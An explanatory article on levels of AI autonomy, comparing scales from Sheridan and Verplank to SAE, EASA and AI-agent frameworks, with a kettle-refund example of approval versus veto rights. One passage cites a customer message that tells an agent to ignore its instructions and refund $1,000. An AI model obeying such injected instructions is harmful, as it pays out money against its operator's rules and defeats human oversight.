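# Levels of AI autonomy at work: how scales assign human roles and approval rights, and what workers prefer

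## What an autonomy level specifies

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale of how far a system acts without a person's involvement. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an early and still much-cited scale, with ten levels, in a 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Engineers, regulators and companies have since written others for cars, aircraft, office software and industrial equipment. A typical scale runs from a person doing the work with the machine helping on request to the machine doing the work while the person watches or is absent.

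Newer scales cover AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools or controlling equipment. An agent can send a letter, change a record or pay out money itself, whereas a simple chatbot produces text and a person then decides what to do with it. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide beforehand which of these actions it may take alone.

### One refund, four arrangements

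Suppose an online shop sells a kettle for £60 and the customer writes to say it arrived cracked. The shop runs an AI agent that can read the message, look up the order, check the returns policy and instruct the payment system. The shop could divide the work between the agent and a customer-service supervisor in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What the supervisor can do | If the supervisor does nothing |
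| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI suggests | Recommends a £60 refund | Pay it, pay a different sum, send a new kettle or refuse | The customer gets nothing |
| The AI acts after approval | Prepares the payment and holds it | Release the payment or refuse it | The payment waits |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | Gives notice that it will pay at 5 p.m. | Stop the payment before 5 p.m. | The money goes out at 5 p.m. |
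| The AI acts and reports | Pays at once and logs the payment | Try to recover the money, or change the rules for next time | The money has already gone |

The software has the same abilities in every row, and only the supervisor's rights change. Decision authority is the right to choose which action to take, and a supervisor who merely receives suggestions holds all of it. An approval right is narrower, because it only lets a named person hold an action until they agree to it. By the time the payment reaches the supervisor for approval, the agent has already chosen a refund over a replacement and set the amount. Some systems return much of the decision to the reviewer. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe pauses at which a person may correct the agent's output as well as accept or reject it.

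A veto right is the right to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead, whereas an approval right holds the action until someone agrees to it. If a shop handles 200 refunds a day and the supervisor is off sick for a day, an approval right leaves 200 customers waiting, while a veto right lets all 200 payments through without anyone checking them.

A software setting can turn a right of approval into a veto. HiveMQ, which sells software for industrial data, offers a "supervised" setting in which an agent submits an action for review and waits. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, if nobody replies within a set period, the agent applies a timeout action that the customer chose in advance. A timeout action that let the agent proceed would leave the reviewer with only a veto and a deadline for using it, even though the setting is called "supervised". In *Establish tiered human oversight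 and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a refund, it is hard to say which default is safe, because paying costs the shop money and delaying a valid claim may breach the customer's statutory rights.

At the highest level of the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the user has an off-switch that can shut down all of the agent's activity in an emergency, but cannot change the agent's course. A supervisor with only that switch would have to halt every other refund to save the £60.

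### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe such arrangements by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The Australian Government's *Key terms* for agentic AI defines these positions fairly strictly. A human in the loop reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. This describes the supervisor who receives suggestions and, more or less, the one who approves payments. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and intervenes when necessary, as the supervisor with a veto does. When the human is out of the loop, the system decides without any human interaction.

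When a system acts and then reports, the human may be "on" or "out of" the loop, depending on whether anybody reads the log in time to intervene. Human Rights Watch faced the same difficulty in a 2012 report on weapons. It defined a human on the loop as an operator who can override the robot, but counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

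Other sources use "in the loop" more loosely. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to have a human in the loop who actively checks the agent's decisions. In one of its four worked examples, an agent processes refunds and someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews its exchanges with customers. The business refines the prompts if, say, the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy. Under the Australian definitions, that reviewer is on the loop rather than in it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price use "the loop" interchangeably with an algorithmic decision-making process. On that reading, almost any human involvement would count as being in the loop.

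*The human in the loop is not a governance model*, an article in the trade magazine Manufacturing Today, objects that a factory adopting the phrase "human in the loop" still has to work out which decisions need approval, how fast a person must respond, what evidence that person should see and who is accountable afterwards. The objection seems right, because supervisors need to know what they may stop and by when, and "in the loop" only describes their position in the process.

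### Capability, permission, role and accountability

Autonomy scales often use one number to describe four different things: what the system can do, what it is allowed to do, what the person does, and who is responsible for the result.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose this extent separately from capability, which is what a system is able to do. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, however capable it is, and a weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Some researchers do not separate the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy levels rise with the generality of the AI. It adds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy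 rely on capability benchmarks. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also closely resembles a capability benchmark, because an agent earns the top level by completing the tasks to a set standard with no help.

Permission is what the system may do. Companies already separate it from ability for staff. A new clerk may know how to issue a £2,000 refund and still need a signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, apply this distinction to the company's AI agents in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). One agent finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and launches a repair job. They rate it as able to do all of this alone, but a person still approves the consequential steps because an ill-judged repair job can corrupt other data downstream.

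A permission also needs something to enforce it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* illustrates its safety checks with a customer message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection, as the trade article ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* points out, if the payment system allows it to go over. The surest limit is to withhold the tool. Feng and colleagues, like Safin and Balta, use the word "agency" for this side of the matter, meaning roughly what the agent's tools and data allow it to affect. An agent that can only look up orders cannot pay a refund at any autonomy level. (The word is a trap for readers of the Human Agency Scale, where the agency in question is the human's.)

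The person's role is to drive the work, share it, approve actions or watch. Role usually follows from permission, since an agent that may not make payments alone needs somebody to approve them. But people with the same approval right can have very different jobs. A supervisor with an hour to clear 300 pending refunds has twelve seconds for each, while a colleague with only three has far more time to consider them. Experiments are needed to find out how often approval catches errors, because the approval right alone doesn't determine it.

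Accountability is the duty to answer for the result, and it moves much less than the other three. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

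That chatbot could only give information, not make payments, and the company was still held responsible for what it said. This is a single small-claims ruling about a misleading statement, so it does not settle much about agents that move money. But the CMA also says that British businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

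It is less clear who inside the company is responsible. ITWeb gives the example of an agent that pays a refund outside the permitted period for an item the customer never returned. The blame could fall on whoever set up the agent, the technical staff who gave it access to payments, or the manager who approved it. ITWeb recommends naming a business owner with authority over the agent's purpose and limits. The interviews in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* similarly suggest that a company that removes a manual approval still has to explain and support the outcome.

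### Setting a level and raising it

A company can set an autonomy level for a whole job, for one task within the job, or for a single action. "Our customer-service AI runs at level 4" describes a whole job, so it doesn't show how the AI will handle a particular refund claim. ITWeb gives a more detailed example, in which an agent drafts replies independently, pays refunds that meet specific conditions, and refers disputed or larger claims to a manager. AWS sorts individual actions into three tiers: those the agent takes on its own, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those it holds for approval. Safin and Balta treat a fixed pause for human review as a change in the autonomy level at that one step. Singapore's government similarly calls on organisations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance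 Framework for Agentic AI*.

Much depends on whether an action is reversible, meaning that somebody can undo its effects with acceptable expense and effort. Safin and Balta argue that reversibility is a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A manager's approval, for example, does not make a payment easier to recover. Zheng and colleagues class an agent's change to a code repository as reversible and its control command to a chemical process as irreversible. A refund lies between these extremes, since the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it. Five hundred wrong refunds of £20 would cost £10,000 without any of them exceeding a £50 limit, which is why ITWeb also calls for controls on cumulative activity.

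"Progressive" autonomy means raising the level in steps as evidence accumulates. The shop might have the agent suggest refunds for a month while the supervisor decides each case independently. If they nearly always agree, the shop could let the agent prepare payments for approval, and later pay claims under £30 on its own. OpenAI describes a similar approach when it lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", though the phrase doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. Manufacturing Today is more specific about the evidence: comparison with the judgments of experienced staff, a count of false positives, and the system's behavior in unusual conditions. It also warns that confidence earned on one type of decision does not carry over to another, and that authority should be reduced when data or conditions change. Zheng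 and colleagues keep the two ratings separate, so a company can easily withdraw a permission without reassessing the agent's capability.

Sources use the word "progressive" differently. AWS applies "progressive autonomy" to a coding tool with just two modes, supervised and autopilot. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* uses "progressive governance" to mean that safeguards should expand as agents become able to do more.

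Levels also rise without anyone deciding on a policy. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share passed 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. In terms of the refund example, they give up an approval right and rely on a veto right. That may be a sensible trade, but each user makes it based on their own experience, and nobody has to check that the experience justifies it.

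### Which way the numbers run

Scales differ in what a higher number means. On the five-level scales of Feng and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues, it means more machine autonomy. On the Human Agency Scale, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, it means more human involvement, from H1, where the AI works alone, to H5, where continuous human involvement is essential. In 2026 the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body, borrowed the name for a version that runs in the opposite direction, from human-driven work at HAS 1 to AI-driven work at HAS 5.

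A comparison of autonomy scales has to cover how each scale defines its levels, who holds authority at each level, and what workers want, because a level's number alone does not show these things. Workers' preferences cannot be inferred from the other two. For example, a supervisor who spends every morning approving refunds might be glad to hand them all to an AI system, or might consider the awkward cases the best part of the job.

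## The ten-level scale of 1978 and its revision in 2000

Sheridan and Verplank devised their scale for teleoperators, machines with cameras, motors and often an arm that a person controls from a distance. Their 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, was produced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's undersea work, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on a related robot arm. Divers were by then nearing the depth where the work became too dangerous, and nobody could build a robot that could handle unfamiliar repairs by itself. Remote control by hand was possible but slow, because the arms were clumsy, the water was often murky and signals could arrive late.

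Sheridan's group favoured a compromise called supervisory control. A computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes over or gives it new instructions. T. L. Brooks, a student at the MIT laboratory, was building one such system, SUPERMAN. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and stored a short program by pressing buttons. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and started again. Once the nut came free, a second program dropped it in a box. The operator could take back control at any point by pulling on the control stick.

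The computer did nearly all the handling here, and the operator made every decision about what to do. This division of work is hard to describe if a system must be either automated or not, which was the popular view at the time. Sheridan writes in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were proposed to counter this view.

### The ten levels

The scale grades a single decision, such as whether an underwater vehicle should close a valve, by how much of it the computer handles. The table paraphrases the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which later writers usually quote. The 1978 wording differs at a few levels.

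| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the operator approves | The action waits |
| 6 | Announces an action and allows a limited time for a veto | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
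| 7 | Acts, then always tells the operator | The action has happened and the operator knows |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the operator only if asked | The action has happened and the operator does not know |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the operator only if the computer judges that it should | The action has happened and the operator may or may not know |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the operator | The action has happened and the operator had no part in it |

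The operator's rights change between levels 4 and 7. From level 2 to level 4, the computer only shortens the list of options, and from level 7 upwards, the main change is in how much it tells the operator. At level 4, an operator who agrees with the recommendation still has to close the valve. At level 5, the operator has an approval right and only needs to say "yes". At level 6, the operator has a veto right, and at level 7, the operator only receives a report. The four ways of handling the cracked kettle correspond to levels 4, 5, 6 and 7.

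As with the refunds, moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy when the computer detects a leak, the oil keeps flowing at level 5, while at level 6 the valve closes on schedule, even if it is the wrong valve.

Level 6 also depends on how long the operator has to stop the action. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank had the computer inform the human in plenty of time to do so, whereas the 2000 version gives the human a restricted time. An untethered underwater vehicle usually communicates by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, its notice takes two seconds to reach the operator and a veto takes two seconds to get back. With a three-second limit, the valve closes before any veto can arrive, so the operator is really at level 7. A one-minute limit leaves the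 operator 56 seconds to look at the picture and decide.

In the 1978 wording, the human at level 1 does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out, so SUPERMAN's nut program would count as level 1 even though the arm did all the turning and pulling. At level 10, the computer also decides whether the job needs doing.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A scale that puts SUPERMAN at the bottom is measuring how much of the choosing the computer does, and not much else. Parasuraman and Wickens, both psychologists, joined Sheridan in 2000 to deal with this. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages and gave each a level of its own:

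- **Acquiring information.** At a low level, a machine helps to point a sensor. Higher up, it sorts and highlights what comes in, and at a high level it filters out what it treats as irrelevant.
- **Analysing information.** A simple aid extends a trend into the future. A more advanced one combines several readings into a single value.
- **Choosing an action.** The ten levels apply most directly here.
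- **Acting.** The level depends on how much of the physical or clerical work the machine replaces. Their example was a photocopier, which may leave the user to sort and staple the pages or do both itself.

Two shops could divide up the refund for the kettle in nearly opposite ways.

| Stage | Shop A | Shop B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring | High: the agent collects the order, the courier's record and the customer's photo | Low: the supervisor looks everything up and types it in |
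| Analysing | Medium: the agent marks the crack in the photo, and the supervisor judges whether the claim is genuine | Medium: the agent scores the claim, and the supervisor can correct the score |
| Choosing | Low (level 2): the agent lists a refund, a replacement and a refusal | High: the agent settles on a refund, and the supervisor cannot change it |
| Acting | High: once the supervisor chooses, the agent pays, writes to the customer and updates the stock record | Low: the supervisor makes the payment by hand |

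The supervisor in Shop A has full decision authority and almost no clerical work, while the supervisor in Shop B does the clerical work and has no decision authority. "Medium automation" would be a fair average for both shops despite this difference.

The agent's work in the early stages can also weaken a right that the supervisor holds at a later stage. The supervisor keeps the same formal authority but may have worse evidence for using it. In Shop A, the supervisor sees only what the agent has collected. If the agent leaves out the courier's photo of an undamaged parcel, the supervisor may approve a claim that they would otherwise have refused.

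To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues propose that a designer start with a provisional level for each stage and then consider how it would affect the person. They name four effects:

- mental workload
- situation awareness, meaning how well the person knows what is going on and what is likely to happen next
- complacency, or the habit of not checking a machine that is usually right
- loss of skill through lack of practice

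The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, adjusts the levels and repeats the process. For risky decisions, they advise a low level of automation at the choosing stage, even where the machine does most of the collecting and analysing. They recommend that a designer who still automates such a decision heavily leave the person some part in carrying it out, so that the person has a last chance to notice a mistake.

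These criteria often conflict. If Shop A's agent also recommended an outcome, the supervisor would get through the queue faster but might gradually get worse at spotting false claims. The shop might accept that because a mistake costs only £60, but a hospital choosing drug doses might not. The 2000 article seems to go too far in describing the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because the designer still has to predict how people will respond to each level and decide how much each effect matters.

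### Uneven steps and moving levels

Rating each stage separately answers one objection to the scale but leaves others. The levels rank systems by how automated they are, but do not measure how much they differ. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does not respond, while moving from level 8 to level 9 only changes who decides whether the operator gets a report. A system at level 8 is therefore not twice as automated as one at level 4, and an average of levels has no clear meaning.

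A system also changes level while it works, which was one of the main complaints in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its report on drones and other unmanned vehicles urged the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. It pointed out that several functions run at the same time and each may have its own division of labour. A drone can follow its route automatically while a person works the camera, so it is at two levels at once, and the division may change again for landing.

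The board also complained that the military services had turned the levels into roadmaps, with each higher level as a milestone, so developers aimed for a more autonomous vehicle instead of the best combination of person and machine. According to the board, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff as soon as something unexpected happened. It also thought that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines beyond anyone's control, although people supervise every such system to some degree.

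The board describes the damage in stronger terms than its evidence supports. Its most striking figure is that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by drones. But the board attributed that number to demand, since planners had expected 20 patrols and commanders came to want 85, around the clock. The figure shows that automated aircraft still needed staff, but not that a scale of levels was to blame.

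The Defense Science Board wanted designers to write down which functions belong to the computer and which to a person, instead of assigning a level. Designers would check this division first for everyone from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, then for each phase of the mission, and then for side effects. For example, a planning program that finds the best route under expected conditions may cope badly with surprises. This approach takes much more work than picking a number, and the board offered it as an untested starting point for others to refine.

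The board blamed later readers more than Sheridan. It wrote that most of the roadmaps relied on popularised versions of his early work (which it credited to NASA, not the Navy). He had meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, it said, but people had misread them as a series of steps in difficulty, with each vehicle staying at one level for a whole mission. Sheridan makes a similar defence in his textbook, where he says the 1978 report was not meant to guide design. This is convincing for the 1978 report, because its scale covered one decision at a time, but less so for the 2000 article, which Sheridan co-wrote and which was presented as a way to help designers decide what to automate.

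### The dispute over whether levels help designers

The argument culminated in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University and himself a critic of the research, wrote the lead article, and other specialists replied. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the conceptual complaints his article covers: that designers should never use certain levels, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question.

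Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the levels but repair them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) summarizes the proposal that researchers should describe how people actually respond at various levels and use those descriptions to build frameworks detailed enough for design. As an example, Kaber worked out the standard levels for automated driving in finer detail.

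In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that the levels predict human performance poorly in complex workplaces. The two had spent twenty years on simulator studies of complex process control, and they said most of the experiments behind the levels used students doing laboratory tasks. They thought the concept itself was at fault, so finer levels would not predict performance any better.

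They also describe practitioners' attempts to use the levels. A group working on automated oil drilling had gone over two scales, one of them Sheridan and Verplank's, in five or six meetings. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Several airlines began by defining levels of automation as a strict hierarchy but gave this up because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that do not form a hierarchy.

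Jamieson and Skraaning add two questions that came up while they were planning highly automated nuclear plants. Should the crew communicate with many automated agents or with one that relays messages for the rest? Should one crew member handle that communication, or should everyone be able to follow it? They found nothing in the research on levels that helped with either question. An office running a dozen AI agents would face both questions too.

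According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep the levels because they are convenient and because researchers have nothing better to give designers. They reply that a model with poor predictions is not very convenient, and that waiting for a replacement makes it harder to find one. They also point out that work on the levels, which Kaber had described as still in its infancy, was 65 years old.

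Wickens sides with the defenders in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), using the idea of a "degree of automation", which combines stage and level. The degree rises when a machine does more at any one stage or when its help extends to a later stage. As it rises, designers can expect better performance while the automation works and more trouble when it fails. Wickens argues that simpler or more elaborate versions of this model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about design. The trade-off gives designers a rule of thumb, but it is based on the same body of experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning distrust.

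Sheridan was more sceptical than Wickens. EE World quotes a passage in which he doubts that anyone can make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expects the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". John Lee, another contributor, suggested that designers would gain more from using several perspectives than from further refining the single question of who does what.

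The critics have the better case on prediction, but their case against using levels as a description is weaker. The drilling engineers wanted help with designing equipment, which a ten-level scale was unlikely to provide. A shop deciding whether a payment should wait for the supervisor needs only the distinction between level 5 and level 6, which doesn't depend on the experimental results.

### The old scale as a reference for AI agents

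Papers on AI agents still start from the 1978 scale, though they seldom use all ten levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a method for grading the risk of a company's agents, traces graded automation to the 1978 scale but uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues for its own grading.

A software development proposal from two Finnish universities is more closely linked to the older scale. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) offer a template for describing who does what in a team of people and AI agents. They grade autonomy by four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, splitting it into smaller ones, starting new tasks, and changing how the team works together. They match the resulting five levels to ranges on the older scale.

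| Level | What the AI may do | Range on the ten-level scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0, passive tool | Nothing on its own authority | 1 |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Make suggestions | 2 to 4 |
| AL2, delegated executor | Carry out the tasks it receives | 5 to 6 |
| AL3, proactive actor | Also split up its work and start new tasks within it, with human approval for critical decisions | 6 to 7 |
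| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Also change who takes part and how the work flows, under human oversight | 8 to 10 |

The template addresses the objection that systems change level as they work. Hasan and colleagues treat autonomy as the result of the task, the context and the way the team collaborates, not as a fixed property of the agent. Their example is a tool in which several AI agents help a user decide what a new piece of software should do. While the team drafts requirements, one agent writes them and is at AL2, and the "developer" and "quality assurance" agents only comment, at AL1. When the team moves on to ranking the requirements, those two agents produce their own rankings and rise to AL2, though the tool is the same. Hasan and colleagues present this as a vision and apply it only on paper, so nobody yet knows whether such a description helps a working team.

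The 1978 scale also mostly leaves out splitting up work and starting new tasks. Sheridan and Verplank graded a decision that somebody had already put to the computer, except at level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job at all. An agent that breaks a large job into thirty smaller ones creates thirty more decisions, and a single level for the original request does not determine who makes them.

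The two scales match loosely, especially in the middle, and Hasan and colleagues offer the comparison only as a guide to interpretation. AL2 covers both level 5 and level 6, so an agent that waits for approval gets the same grade as one that goes ahead unless somebody objects. At AL3 a person must approve critical decisions, but the corresponding levels, 6 and 7, do not require approval.

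## Driving and aviation levels in standards and rules

The 1978 scale grades one decision at a time, which suits closing a valve better than driving a car. A driver corrects the steering and speed almost continuously, and nobody could approve each correction. The best-known scale for cars therefore bases its levels on who does which part of the driving.

SAE International, an engineering association, issued its driving automation scale in 2014 as document J3016. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, from 0 to 5, for systems that perform some or all of the "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination. A car whose only automation is an emergency brake that acts for a second or two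 is still at Level 0, because the braking is not sustained.

SAE International's *Automated driving*, a summary of the 2014 version, separates the levels by who steers and controls speed, who monitors the road, and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over on failure | Where the system works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
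| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Some conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Some conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

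Traffic jam assist, a typical Level 2 system, keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front on a congested motorway. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take control with or without a warning. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which sets out the roles in J3016, adds that the driver decides when to switch the system on and off, and that the system must disengage as soon as the driver wants it to. The driver therefore has a veto right but no approval right, because the system can steer without the driver approving each action first.

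### What a Level 3 user must do

Before switching on a Level 3 system, the driver has to check that the car is ready and judge that the conditions are suitable. Once the system is on, the driver becomes the "fallback-ready user", who is not driving but must be able to take over. They must respond promptly to a request to intervene, the system's signal that a human should take control. They must also react to obvious faults that trigger no signal, such as a broken steering part that makes the car pull to one side. Once in control, they either drive on or bring the car to a safe stop.

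The user need not watch the road, keep their hands on the wheel or check how well the system is driving. Under J3016 they could read a novel, though traffic law may be stricter. They could not sleep or climb into the back seat, because they would be unable to respond in time.

The handover is the hard part because it gives control to someone who has not been paying attention, often just when driving has become difficult. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h gives ten seconds' notice that it cannot cope with the roadworks ahead. It covers about 300 metres in that time. The user has to stop reading, look up, work out which lane is closing and check for a lorry alongside before deciding what to do, whereas a Level 2 driver should already know most of this.

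Longer notice would help, but the system can only give it if it detects the problem early. It can predict the end of the stretch of motorway where it works, but it has much less warning of a mattress falling off a van. Making the system more reliable does not entirely solve the handover problem either, because rarer handovers give the user less practice and less reason to expect one.

In the older wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system drives on the expectation that the human will respond appropriately to a request to take over, while a Level 4 system does all the driving even if the human does not. This distinction became less clear with the 2021 revision, which, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, clarified that a Level 3 system may have some automated fallback. Such a car might brake to a stop if the human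 doesn't respond, but its design still relies on a response.

The car levels have become a model for other scales. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes six levels for AI agents that deliberately echo J3016, and the Digital Twin Consortium claims that its industrial scale matches the SAE levels. However, the level numbers do not transfer easily. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a Level 1 agent needs approval for every action, while a Level 1 car holds its speed or its lane without approval. At Level 3, Reavis's agent might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and pause to ask a human about anything larger. A car at 110 km/h cannot pause for an answer, so a Level 3 agent is much easier to supervise than a Level 3 car, at least when the agent's work can wait.

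### The aviation agency's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and writes detailed aviation rules. Its levels for AI start from the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues and add a grade for how much authority the human keeps. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 and still the latest final version, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The "end user" is the person who works with the system, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

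| Level | What the AI system does | End user's authority | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Predicts an aircraft's rate of climb for an air traffic controller |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose an action | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Carries out decisions automatically under the user's direction | Full | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot decides to go around |
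| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under the user's supervision | Partial | Acts as a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a user who can override it when safety or security requires | Limited, upon alerting | Flies a fleet of drones while an operator responds to alerts and can end one drone's flight |
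| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | None given |

By September 2026, EASA had added a Level 0 below its existing levels. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities describes Level 0 as AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision (EASA, 2026).

"Full" authority means something different at 2A than at Level 1. At the height where an aircraft must either land or climb away, a 2A system may choose to land without the pilot's approval. The pilot has full authority because they can check every decision and intervene in every action. The equivalent in the refund example would be a supervisor with a veto.

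At 2B, the human can still intervene in any action, but the AI makes some decisions relatively independently. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI manages the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. The pilot does not interfere with the throttle while the AI has that task. The pilot and the AI must share an understanding of the situation and be able to redistribute the work as it changes, so the virtual co-pilot needs to communicate in ordinary language. At 3A, the human usually waits for an alert, which creates a handover problem much like the one in a Level 3 car, except that a drone operator may have to oversee a whole fleet.

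Approval is hard to classify in this scheme. Suppose a pilot accepts a suggested radio frequency and the radio then retunes itself. The concept paper places the suggestion at Level 1B, where the user carries out the action. Under a note that follows, Level 1 can include some automatic action, which does not affect the classification. But Level 2A explicitly includes systems that carry out a user's decision, such as by setting the aircraft up for its approach. The radio could reasonably go at either level, and a company that is unsure has to assume the higher one.

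The agency gives each AI system one fixed level, the highest that any of its functions reaches. This avoids the problem of moving levels that the Defense Science Board raised about drones. A virtual co-pilot with a 2B function stays at 2B even if it spends most of a flight suggesting radio frequencies. Under the 2024 text, only systems containing machine learning get a level, so a conventional autopilot has none, however much of the flying it does. The agency uses the level to decide how much evidence to demand before approval, but the level gives little information about what the pilot is doing at a given moment.

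The level also does not measure danger. Aviation engineers separately rank software and equipment by how serious a failure would be. In the 2024 paper, EASA rules out machine learning in the most critical classes for now, whatever its AI level. An AI that controlled a passenger jet's landing would probably fall into those classes, so the agency's 2A example may not be approved for some time.

### How far the aviation rules have moved

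The concept paper is guidance, and the agency is still turning it into rules. On 10 November 2025, the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them (Levels 1 and 2), but not Level 3.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026. In September, about ten months after the consultation opened, the agency had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

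Work on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft explores operations in which the human is present only remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Much of the cockpit AI being demonstrated is less ambitious. FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition the agency ran in September, helps crews organise information and compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, told AVweb that the pilot remains the decision-maker. By that description, it would be a 1B system.

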